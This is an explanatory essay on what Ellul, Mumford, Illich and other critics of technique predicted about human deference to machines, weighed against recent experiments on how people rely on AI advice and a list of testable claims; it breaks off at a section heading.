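# What twentieth-century critics of technique predicted about human deference to AI

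## Who were the critics of technique, and how is deference to AI measured?

The critics of technique were a loose group of twentieth-century writers who argued that modern methods, machines and organisations were taking decisions away from the people who lived with them. Among the most widely read were Jacques Ellul, a French law professor, Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest who gave up his Church duties, and Lewis Mumford, an American critic of cities and architecture. Some of their predictions concern how readily people replace their own answers with a machine's, which psychologists and computer scientists now measure.

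Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux, read Marx as a law student in 1930 and converted to Christianity two years later. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post, and he spent the rest of the war farming and helping the Resistance before returning to teaching. His main book on the subject came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, as *The Technological Society*; *The Technological System* followed in 1977. English readers tend to take his word *technique* to mean "technology", and *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, traces basic misreadings to that translation. Ellul meant "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field, so the term covers filing procedures and advertising campaigns as well as lathes. He came to think that technique was displacing capitalism as the main force in social change, partly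 because Soviet and capitalist economies had such similar goals. When he wrote the first book, computers were room-sized calculators used by governments and large firms. By 1977 he gave them a larger role, linking technical systems that had developed separately.

Illich (1926–2002) came from Vienna, worked as a parish priest among Puerto Ricans in New York, and then ran a centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, that taught missionaries to question their work. He withdrew from Church service in 1969. He is known for a series of short books from the 1970s, including *Deschooling Society*, *Tools for Conviviality*, *Energy and Equity* and *Medical Nemesis*. They argue that schools, transport and medicine work against their own purpose once they grow past a certain size. *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems*, a profile on the educational site infed, describes him as "something of a forgotten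 figure" from the 1980s on. These books hardly mention computers, though *Deschooling Society* presents one favourably, as a way to match people who want to learn the same thing.

Mumford (1895–1990) began as something of an optimist, but after a war that killed his son and ended with the atomic bomb, he dismissed his *Technics and Civilization* (1934) as a museum piece. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he introduced the megamachine, his name for a large organisation of people and devices that works as one machine under central command. Of the three critics, he had the most to say about computers. Loeb recounts in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that Mumford thought computers were closed systems that could follow a program but never invent one, and feared that a "Central Computer" would take the place of a king. But he wrote that computers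 were useful so long as the people employing them would "reserve the right for ultimate decision".

Other critics raised related concerns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) against shifting responsibility for decisions onto machines. Günther Anders, a German philosopher, described in 1956 the shame people feel when faced with products more perfect than themselves. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some decisions should stay with people however capable computers become. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea that technology is out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992) portrayed a culture that looks to technology for its authority.

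Most of these writers knew the computer as a mainframe, owned by an institution and run by specialists. A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and anyone with a phone can consult one. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. By early November 2026 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to figures from the company's Adam Fry in Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use it more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. Agents have begun to reach the same public. OpenAI repeated its user figure in December at a press briefing on personal agents, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site DoNews that cites Bloomberg. Much present-day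 reliance on computers is therefore an individual's choice, made several times a day, which makes it easier to study than the workings of a megamachine.

### Deference, delegation and trust

Deference means adopting a machine's answer or choice in place of one's own judgment, as when a driver takes the turning that a navigation system recommends. Delegation means handing over a task or decision for the system to carry out, as a passenger in a driverless car does. The distinction matters for evidence because a person who defers still has a chance to refuse, and an experimenter can count refusals.

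*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual abilities. Trust can exceed those abilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It can also fall short, as when workers in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Experiments on AI advice mostly observe behaviour, so in them trust calibration means how closely people's reliance on a system matches its reliability.

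Over-reliance is following AI output when it is wrong, or following it more often than its reliability justifies. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, or following it less often than its reliability justifies. The same person can meet one half of either definition without meeting the other.

### The two rates

To judge reliance, an experimenter needs to know how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both, and someone who decides by tossing a coin scores 50% on both. The difference between the two rates shows how well a person tells right advice from wrong.

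In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) offered students eight AI suggestions for revising a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. They compared two groups, with 129 students in all. Students who only had to choose accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to write down a reason for each choice accepted 86% and 41%. Total acceptance was somewhat lower in the second group, but the important difference was the gap between acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions, which was 45 points rather than 16, even though many of the written reasons were superficial.

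Often the two rates move together instead. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right predictions and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. For people who saw the AI's estimated probability, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. This second group was more sceptical of right and wrong predictions alike, which helped about as much as it hurt, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

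### A worked example

The following is an illustration. Suppose that a person answers questions with two options and gets 70% right alone. Given an AI's advice, the person follows it 93% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the person's accuracy is therefore

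0.93 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*).

| AI is right | Answers that match the AI's | Person is right | Change from 70% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5% | 56.5% | −13.5 points |
| 70% | 89% | 71% | +1 point |
| 95% | 92% | 89% | +19 points |

The advice breaks even when the AI is about 68.5% accurate. It does harm below that level and helps above it, even though the person's habits stay the same throughout. Someone who looked only at the second column would see the person agreeing with the machine about nine times in ten but could not tell whether the advice helped or harmed, so a high rate of following does not by itself show over-reliance.

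Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found a pattern similar to the bottom half of that table in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). In their study, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions became more accurate.

The 93% and 80% are rounded from a real experiment, but the 70% is invented. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some correctly and others wrongly. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the trials, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The table does not reproduce the experiment's results, because the puzzles were open-ended and people without the chatbot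 solved only 45.8% of them.

It also holds the two rates fixed as the AI improves or worsens, although people can adjust. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after every trial whether it was. When the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy, participants accepted 48% of wrong answers in the first ten of fifty trials and 18% in the last ten, while their acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. Outside a laboratory, few people find out so quickly whether the advice was good.

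The word "follow" can also mislead, because people may reach the AI's answer on their own. Even if the person in the example ignored the AI, they would match its right answers 70% of the time and its wrong answers 30% of the time. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that each puzzle invites, so some of the 79.8% is probably coincidence. Researchers usually address this by recording people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 did so. Researchers can then measure how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. However, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, often on tasks in which they had no stake.

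Even then, the rate depends on which cases are counted. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI misled people in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had first been right. This figure isn't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it is a share of all the questions the players initially got right, apparently including those the AI also got right. When the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%.

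### When deference is reasonable

The person with the 95% accurate adviser ends up at 89%, but would have scored 95% by always following the advice. The person overrides the AI on 7.65% of the questions, and only about one override in eight corrects an error; the rest replace a right answer with a wrong one. On these figures, somebody who accepts wrong advice four times in five is relying on the AI too little.

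The oddity comes from mixing two standards, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates. By the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. By the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate when the person accepts advice from a source that can be expected to do better than they would. If the human has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999%, an unsure human who follows the AI acts sensibly even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, but the outcome-graded standard counts that occasion as a failure. It also grades two identical loan decisions differently if one borrower repays and the other defaults. Shaw and Nave use the critical-sounding term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they concede that deferring to a statistically superior system "may be adaptive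 or even optimal".

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the strategic standard into a calculation. They look only at cases where the human's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the probability that the human then goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's own answer).

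A person's reliance is compared with that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of everything the person can see: the question, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. A person with a higher γ than this ideal over-relies, and one with a lower γ under-relies. The person's shortfall against the ideal is the sum of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. The two losses have different remedies, since telling people how accurate the AI is may eliminate reliance loss without reducing discrimination loss.

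The track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human experts, is a more radical case for deference. If an adviser reliably outperforms you, combining your own reasons with its verdict can only make the result worse, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far. The AI may lack a fact that the user has, and unlike a human expert, it doesn't show hesitation that might reveal a weak answer. Lange thinks people should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but not when the question falls outside the domain where that advantage was shown, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when an equally reliable adviser disagrees, or when they know something the system plausibly did not consider. Much then depends on whether people can recognise those situations, and the person in the worked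 example cannot do so often enough for overriding the AI to improve the results.

Another reason Lange gives for people to keep reasoning for themselves is that expertise declines without use. This is closer to what worried the critics of technique. Someone can follow a very accurate adviser for excellent reasons, get better answers as a result, and still stop exercising the right of ultimate decision that Mumford wanted people to keep.

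## Did the critics make claims that evidence could refute?

Mumford's view that people should keep the right of ultimate decision is a moral judgment that no measurement could refute. He and the other critics also diagnosed the present, forecast the future, and warned of what would happen unless people changed course. They seldom said which of these they were doing. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) was diagnosing his own time when he wrote that the modern megamachine had partly replaced open coercion with "rewards, or seeming rewards". In a letter that Loeb quotes, he forecast that once the computerised system was fully in place, "no decision from birth to death would be left to the individual".

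Evidence can count against a diagnosis or a forecast. A warning is harder to refute, because its author claims only what will happen if people ignore it.

### What the critics said about their own predictions

Mumford evidently thought his predictions could fail, though he set no date for checking them. He wrote that the future he described, "though possible, is not determined". He thought the megamachine drew its power from people's belief in it and would weaken if they stopped believing. According to Loeb, he compared himself to the prophet Jonah and said he would die happy if his tombstone could call him "an absolute fool" whose predictions had all failed.

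Ellul was more explicit. In the foreword to *The Technological Society* he called his account an extrapolation that "may be proved false by events", and added that things would go as he described unless people pulled themselves together or something unforeseen intervened. He denied wanting to show that human beings are determined or that technique is bad. But in the same foreword he took what he called a partisan position among sociologists, holding that an individual's acts and ideas do not at present influence social, political or economic mechanisms. His reply to the charge of determinism therefore depends on distinguishing individuals from society, since a person may choose freely without changing society's course.

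Ellul did not think history had to turn out this way, either. In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) explains that Ellul traced modern technique to five conditions that happened to coincide around 1800: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society that could be reshaped, and a clear intention to exploit technical means. Ellul often wrote as if technique had wishes, but Heystee reads this as a figure of speech, since technique exists only in what people and machines do.

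Later in life Ellul also answered that his sociology was half of his work, and that his theological books, which are about freedom and hope, were the other half. He complained that nobody read the two together. This is a fair answer to readers who thought he had no hope, but it does little to help anyone test his sociology, because an escape through Christian faith implies nothing definite about what a hospital or an insurance firm will do.

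### The charge that technique explains everything

Some of Ellul's first readers objected that his thesis could not be proved wrong. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Samuel Matlack, The New Atlantis, 2014) collects their reactions, including one sociologist's remark that the thesis was unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. The philosopher Albert Borgmann complained in 1984 that Ellul used technology "to explain everything" and left technology itself obscure. Matlack is sympathetic to Ellul, but he gives examples that support the objection. Ellul treated jazz, Montessori schooling, professional sport and careers advice as ways of fitting people to a technical society. It is hard to think what evidence could count against a theory that both jazz and the assembly line confirm.

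*From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015), a sympathetic account of Ellul's theory, shows how the theory avoids refutation. Hanks and Hanks ask how technology can be out of control when American environmentalists won a federal protection agency and laws on clean air and water. They answer that Ellul allowed for such victories, since particular developments are contingent but take place inside a larger tendency. They treat Japan's suppression of firearms in the same way, because it succeeded while the country was isolated but ended in the nineteenth century when foreign powers threatened. They don't count failed and inefficient products as counterexamples either, because they take Ellul to mean that people justify technology in the name of efficiency, whether or not they get any.

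Each of these moves is reasonable on its own, but together they explain away nearly every observation that could count against the theory. A technology that spreads counts as evidence of the tendency, while one that people ban or that fails in use counts as a local exception.

Automatism, as Heystee explains Ellul's term, is a purer case of truth by definition. Once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide, and to the extent that someone does make a meaningful choice, the work is not technical. A surgeon who rejects the recommended procedure is therefore not a counterexample, because under this definition she has stopped doing technical work. But Heystee notes that Ellul also claimed such choices are becoming rarer and matter less, which the definition does not guarantee. Someone could test whether they are becoming rarer by counting them.

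Ellul's translator, John Wilkinson, thought the exaggeration was deliberate, a reduction to absurdity for the sake of clarity. If Wilkinson was right, Ellul wasn't mistaken about jazz, but it becomes unclear when Ellul meant what he wrote. Matlack prefers to compare the concept of technique to a trail map, which leaves out most of the landscape to show how the rest fits together. But a trail map can still be wrong, for example by showing a bridge where there is none. Matlack concedes in The New Atlantis that readers often cannot tell whether Ellul is reporting facts or following out a logic, and thinks this may be the book's worst weakness.

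Some of Ellul's claims could clearly be tested against events. In his last chapter he argued that only a totalitarian dictatorship could achieve the marvels that scientists were promising for the year 2000. Matlack considers most of those promises gross exaggerations but sees important steps towards a few, such as genetic engineering and artificial reproduction. Democracies took many of those steps, which counts somewhat against Ellul, though a defender could say that the full programme would still have needed a dictator. The thesis that technique is the prime mover of all social change probably cannot be tested, but many of the smaller claims within it can.

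### The empirical turn

From the 1980s a new generation of philosophers complained that the older critics had hardly looked at any technologies. Cera's *Beyond the Empirical Turn* reports that the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis grouped Heidegger, Ellul, Arendt, Jonas and Mumford as "the classical philosophers of technology", a label Cera resists. *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (Brey, 2010) adds Illich to the group. Brey summarizes the case against them as being that they saw little good in technology, portrayed it as unstoppable, and wrote so generally that they had little evidence for their grand claims.

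Achterhuis and Peter-Paul Verbeek wanted philosophers to study what particular technologies do in particular settings. According to Bosschaert and Blok (2022) in *The ‘Empirical’ in the Empirical Turn*, Achterhuis and Verbeek reasoned that a critic who starts from the conditions that make all modern technology possible will reach basically the same conclusion about every device. Such a critic uses devices as illustrations and doesn't notice whatever does not fit. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, who edited *The Empirical Turn in the Philosophy of Technology* (2000), objected instead that the older critics had treated technology as a black box and missed the design, production and maintenance that go on inside it.

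The complaint is persuasive when applied to deference. The paper-mill workers who rejected automatic controllers and the ship's crew who trusted a faulty navigation system both lived in what Ellul would call a technological society. His general thesis does not predict which group would trust too much and which too little.

*Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports the further criticism that philosophers of technology often make testable claims without offering evidence, and that some of the claims they repeat, especially determinist ones about technological change, are false. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that Ellul's thesis is true by definition, because observation cannot refute a definition. Both criticisms can be right only if they apply to different statements, which is a good reason to examine each statement by the critics of technique separately.

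The empirical turn has its own weaknesses. Bosschaert and Blok find that its leading figures never made clear what counts as an empirical study. Kroes and Meijers wrote that their main aim was to clarify the concepts used in accurate descriptions of technology, not to supply the descriptions. Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist whom Bosschaert and Blok include in the movement, objected to the belief that technology has a fixed essence that no reform can change, not to abstraction itself.

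Defenders of the older critics reply that a claim about a whole system needs evidence about the system. Bosschaert and Blok cite several philosophers who think that researchers who closely study single devices have lost sight of structural problems. Brey (2003) attributes the difficulty to scale. Researchers who study technologies mostly work on small or medium-sized cases, while theorists of modern society work on very large ones, and it is hard to link the two. *Technique and Control* makes a large-scale claim when it calls the evidence for a social drift towards bigger and more centralised organisations "overwhelming". Records of the size and reach of organisations over many decades could refute that claim, but interviews with the users of one computer program could not.

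The reply is sound, but defenders must then say which records would count against them, and that is harder than it looks. An essay by criticalmaas in the newsletter *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies that took surprising technical paths, and argues for being generous about which cases to admit as evidence. Ellul could have accepted them all and kept his thesis. He held that before modern times techniques were local, spread slowly and stayed subordinate to the rest of life, so he would expect premodern peoples to go their own way. Only refusals of techniques by modern, connected societies could count against his thesis.

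When the critics made claims about individuals, they can't be defended by saying that they were writing about systems. Ellul described what happens to a person who has to choose a method, so studies of people making that choice provide direct evidence about whether he was right.

### Six claims that could fail

Taken apart in this way, the critics' work contains at least six claims about deference and control that observations could count against.

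| Claim | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivalry and efficiency settle adoption, so refusals do not last. | Ellul | Competing states or firms refuse an effective technique for decades while rivals use it, and do not give way. |
| 2. The person in charge merely registers what the method shows to be best. | Ellul | People in charge often reject the recommended option for reasons the method leaves out, and their decision stands. |
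| 3. People trust computers beyond their reliability. | Weizenbaum | People rely on computers less when the computers get worse, and reject good advice as often as they accept bad. |
| 4. Past a threshold, a tool weakens the ability it serves. | Illich | Heavy, long-term users do as well without the tool as similar people who never had it. |
| 5. Rewards buy consent to lost control. | Mumford | Larger rewards do not make people readier to give up control, or people leave once they see what they have lost. |
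| 6. Institutions treat the computer as final authority. | Mumford, Postman | Officials regularly overturn the computer's output when someone objects, at no cost to themselves. |

Claims 1 and 4 need a number before anyone can test them. No ban can refute "refusals do not last" until someone specifies how long a refusal must last, because a ban that has held for fifty years may still collapse later. Illich's threshold has a similar problem, because a defender can always say that a harmless tool has not reached it yet.

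The claims also conflict, so the same result can support one critic and count against another. If a computer is the better judge, people who always follow it are evidence for Ellul's claim 2 and against Weizenbaum's claim 3. If rivalry forces everyone to adopt a system, the rewards Mumford described would explain little of its adoption. The claims should therefore be judged separately.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

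Even when people behave as a critic predicted, they may be doing so for a different reason. Doctors who follow a diagnostic program 95% of the time look like Ellul's mere registrars, but they are delegating sensibly if they know the program is right more often than they are. To tell the difference, a researcher can vary the program's accuracy or the seriousness of a mistake and measure how much the doctors rely on the program. Sensible delegators would rely less on a worse program, but doctors who had stopped judging would not.

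People also take advice from accountants, relatives and strangers giving directions, so some of their trust in computers may be trust they would place in any adviser who sounded sure. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone identical advice, telling half of them that it came from a person and the other half that it came from a computer. If both halves follow it equally often, the experiment has shown something about advice in general but nothing specific to computers, and claim 3 becomes much less interesting.

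Commercial and political interests offer a third explanation, and a serious one for claim 1. In *Do Artifacts have Politics*, Winner describes the common view that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, and grants that this view is a useful corrective to naive determinism. Nuclear power illustrates it well. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the owners of nuclear plants would owe after an accident. Hanks and Hanks point out that full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive, and they treat the law as an example of large technologies overriding public resistance. The law can be read at least as easily as a government's favour to an industry, because the plants would not have needed it if efficiency alone had determined whether they were built.

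This objection applies less to Mumford. He expected computers to strengthen the people who already held power, and he attributed the extravagant hopes for them to the "pecuniary-pleasure" centre. Evidence of a profit motive would fit his account, so testing claim 5 requires checking whether the rewards change what people will accept.

Poor design is the most ordinary explanation and often the easiest to check. A clerk who needs eight clicks and a supervisor's signature to overrule a program will probably do so less often than one who needs a single click. If redesigning the screen changes the clerk's behaviour, the old screen was at least part of the cause. The students accepted fewer flawed AI suggestions when they had to write down a reason, which suggests that even a small change in procedure can reduce deference. A follower of Ellul might answer that organisations choose the quick screen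 because it is efficient. That may be true, but it is a claim about how organisations buy software and needs evidence about those purchases.

### Hindsight, and warnings that work

People who read these books today know what came next and will notice the passages that fit. Loeb quotes Mumford's prediction that the computer would monitor every action and conversation, and finds it more revealing about Google, Facebook and National Security Agency surveillance than many later writings. The prediction does resemble what happened, but Mumford expected one Central Computer to be in command, and Loeb makes several companies fit by treating them as parts of a larger megamachine. A fair count would also include Mumford's belief that computers could never invent a program, since AI systems now write programs every day. Loeb admits that readers' verdicts on Mumford probably depend a good deal on whether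 they share Mumford's outlook.

There is also a selection effect. A reviewer of Mumford's book in The New York Review of Books remarked on the "flourishing market for predictions of doom". With so many gloomy forecasts, some were bound to come out roughly right, and those are the ones people quote fifty years later. The best protection against this is to write down what a claim rules out before looking at the evidence.

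Warnings raise the opposite problem, because a warning that works can look like a false prophecy. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed, they mend their ways, and God spares them. Ellul's proviso about people asserting themselves allows the same defence, but anyone who uses it ought to show that people heard the warning and acted on it. That would be difficult for Ellul in France, where hardly anyone noticed his book in 1954. Wilkinson could find only one review, in a London newspaper. Ellul's warning therefore does not explain any departure from his forecast in French offices and factories over the next few years.

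A prediction can also help make itself true. Dotson (2015) points to the social processes that lead people to think a technology is obligatory or unavoidable. *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* describes research in which the idea that one must keep up with technology or be left behind influenced technology leaders' decisions more than any other. This resembles what claim 1 predicts, but the finding is about what the leaders believed, and they could have been wrong about the penalty for waiting. Examining the organisations that held out would test this. If they fell behind, rivalry drove adoption, and if they did as well as everyone else, the belief in rivalry was enough to drive it.

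## Is the spread of technique beyond human choice, as Ellul held?

Ellul made two of the six claims: that refusals of an efficient technique do not last, and that the person in charge merely registers which method is best. Both come from the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, which lists the characteristics of modern technique. He passes over two, rationality and artificiality, as too familiar to need discussion. His account of the other six characteristics begins with a single calculation and ends with a society that nobody controls.

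### Six steps from a calculation to autonomy

Ellul's argument begins with automatism, the idea that a calculation of efficiency leaves nothing to decide. Heystee likens this to working out whether 4 is greater than 3. Ellul calls the person in charge "a device for recording effects and results". People do sometimes drop a method that works well, but in his view only because further analysis has shown it to be less efficient in some other respect. He adds that a machine could do the same. This is his most direct claim about deference, and it implies that judgment is lost before any machine arrives, since a manager who always takes the option with the highest score gives up no judgment by letting a computer take it.

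But a calculation can find the best option only after somebody has decided what to measure. A hospital comparing two programs that read X-rays may prefer the one that misses fewer tumours or the one that raises fewer false alarms, and it can't calculate which matters more. Ellul partly admits this when he refers to an "other point of view", but he doesn't say who chooses the point of view.

Ellul also described technique as self-augmenting. Techniques cause problems that only more technique can solve, so their growth tends to accelerate. Hanks and Hanks give the example of power plants, whose emissions caused acid rain, which led to chimney scrubbers and emissions trading. Ellul accepted that particular fields sometimes stall, but he thought individual inventors mattered little because each discovery follows almost necessarily from earlier ones. Heystee extends the idea to AI. On this reading,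 engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle, not out of curiosity or for money. Heystee presents this as what Ellul would say and gives no history of the field to support it.

The third characteristic is unity, or *unicité* in French. Ellul thought techniques formed a whole from which nobody could remove the bad parts. His main example was the atomic bomb, since he believed that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could produce industrial energy. The history does not support this. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb, which exploded in July 1945, used plutonium made in later reactors. The bomb came before industrial energy for a political reason, which was that the American government paid for those later reactors to get a bomb for the war.

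The fourth step, the necessary linking of techniques, explains how the whole formed. Productive factories needed workers who lived nearby and new commercial methods to sell their goods, and the growing cities then needed planning, schools and mass amusement. Universalism, the fifth, is the spread of this pattern to every country and activity. By the 1950s, ports and ships around the world were built to much the same standards, and even artists depended on techniques of finance and telecommunication to reach the public.

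Autonomy is the sum of the other five characteristics of technique. Ellul held that technical development shapes economies and politics more than they shape it, and that people doing technical work accept only technical reasons, not moral ones, for doing or not doing something. Heystee observes that Ellul makes little effort to prove autonomy and treats it as evident from the earlier steps, so a gap in any of those steps weakens the conclusion.

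The fourth step has such a gap. A city that depends on its electricity grid would suffer badly if it gave up the grid, but it may still have had a choice about which power stations to build. Hanks and Hanks, who defend Ellul, compare technology to a ratchet and say that a large commitment becomes progressively harder to drop, which evidence could support. Ellul goes much further at the start of the last chapter of *The Technological Society* (1964), where he writes of the technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

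Ellul also rejects two remedies in that chapter. Some technicians hoped that new instruments would help people cope with their technical surroundings. The best example Ellul could find was the "thinking machine" that corrects its own errors, as an automatic pilot brings an aircraft back on course. He called such instruments techniques of the second degree "and nothing more". A program that monitors other AI systems would fit the same description. Other technicians wanted to establish scientifically what human beings need and then direct technique towards meeting those needs. Ellul replied that they would have to leave out whatever does not lend itself to mathematics. This is a good reply, and it would hold even if the six steps failed.

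### The computer joins the parts together

In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) explained how computers came to link technical fields that had developed separately. Air traffic could not run without them, and a single machine could pay the staff of all the ministries that had once kept their own payrolls. He compared the network of computers to a nervous system, but warned against extending the comparison beyond this linking function. The system was not yet complete, and he thought most organisations did not understand the computers they had bought. Borrowing a comparison, he likened using a computer for faster bookkeeping to digging a garden with a bulldozer.

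Ellul also argued that people cannot simply judge each invention on its merits and take it or leave it. By the time an invention appears, there is already a gap for it among existing technologies, and that gap determines what it will do. He used this argument against the hope that computers would spread power more widely. They might have done so without a society around them, but they arrived in centralised states where technicians held power, and he expected them to strengthen both centralisation and the technicians' power.

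He was equally dismissive of laws to protect personal files. He reasoned that an honest government would not need them and a dishonest or frightened one would ignore them. This argument goes too far, because it would make every legal limit on the state pointless, including the right to a trial. It leaves out the many governments in between, which might misuse the files if they could but will stop when a court orders them to.

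Another passage in the same book is hard to reconcile with automatism. Ellul writes that a computer can solve problems but cannot make human decisions, because a decision is "the breaking of a Gordian knot" and never the solution to a problem. He gives the example of war, where nobody could have measured in advance the panic that blocked the French army in 1940. The two books agree only if technical choices are automatic and other choices are not, and Ellul never tried to count how many non-technical choices remained.

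Ellul was confident that people would not be replaced partly because of what the computers of the 1970s could not do. He wrote that they had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot", dismissed chess-playing machines as fantasy, and denied that a computer could respond well to anything its programmer had not foreseen. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Ellul's forecast was therefore too mild in one respect, because he thought the limits of computers would leave some decisions to people, and many of those limits have gone.

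Ellul also asked, "how can we prove that the computer is wrong?" He expected people to find the computer's picture of the world truer than the world they lived in, and to accept its results whatever happened. Experiments with faulty advice test that prediction better than the history of adoption, because people who are free to refuse the computer might still believe it too readily.

Ellul's later book *The Technological Bluff*, published in English in 1990, is about belief. Hanks and Hanks describe the bluff as a general cultural condition in which people assume that technology will provide the solution or the way forward. People can argue with this assumption and sometimes give it up, so it is a very different obstacle to choice from automatism, in which a calculation shows one method to be best and leaves nothing to argue about.

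### Winner and reverse adaptation

*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) accepts much of Ellul's account but not its most dramatic conclusion. Winner writes that the lack of steering in modern societies does not mean that "the car literally drives itself". Somebody is at the wheel, but the driver no longer relates to the car simply as a person using a tool.

In a large technical system, hardly anyone takes part in the whole sequence assumed by the simple view, in which a person has a goal, picks a means, uses it, and judges the result by the original goal. Most people take part only at the end, as consumers, and have no say in what the system is for. Others take part in the middle, where the system has to be kept running. Here Winner finds what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the wish to get around becomes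 the wish for a car, and a reader who once stopped to think about a page learns to count words per minute.

Winner's account of school testing explains how people come to settle on one measure, which Ellul's idea of automatism did not. The limits of machine-scored tests came to determine what schools valued. Such tests can record only what a pupil can express by filling in squares with a pencil. Many American pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them, and by the 1970s people were seriously concerned that pupils were losing the ability to write because the tests required no writing. An official of the testing organisation said at the time that teachers would not require writing if the College Board did not.

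What happened next was less automatic. The College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT, its main admissions test, in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. Cost and convenience no doubt mattered, but people made each of those decisions and could have made others.

Winner does not claim that reverse adaptation is inevitable. He says "heroic efforts" might keep technical standards from spreading to the rest of life, though he finds it hard to see how they could succeed in the long run. He also accepts the economist Jacob Schmookler's finding that markets influence which inventions appear, and says only that economic forces may not be decisive. His theory is less dramatic than Ellul's, but it allows reverse adaptation to occur to different degrees, and a study of a particular organisation could show that the theory is wrong there.

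### Who is doing the choosing?

Historians and sociologists object, more basically, that Ellul credits technique with choices made by people, firms and states. *Technique and Control*, though sympathetic to him, says that he tends to downplay the role of business and government in innovation. The Allied armies' need for ballistic calculations drove the early development of the electronic computer, and the United States Department of Defense paid for the network that grew into the internet. The book also draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's work on early printing. The same presses served printers who wanted profit, churches that wanted converts, rulers who wanted official documents and radicals who wanted seditious pamphlets, and the technology did not determine which of them would succeed.

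Hanks and Hanks answer on behalf of Ellul and Winner that no elite is in charge either. Engineers, executives and politicians each understand only part of the system and work within limits that the other parts impose. For example, a subway no longer makes sense once families live in scattered houses far from shops and offices. This is true, but it sets a very high standard for control, since a finance minister can abolish a tax without controlling the economy.

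The most useful cases for choosing between Ellul and this objection are those in which a more efficient method would harm the powerful people who have to approve it. Ellul would expect the method to spread anyway, while his critics would expect those people to block it. Most present uses of AI don't help decide between the two accounts, because the companies that profit from AI are also the ones that call it efficient.

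### Heystee's claim that technology is already out of control

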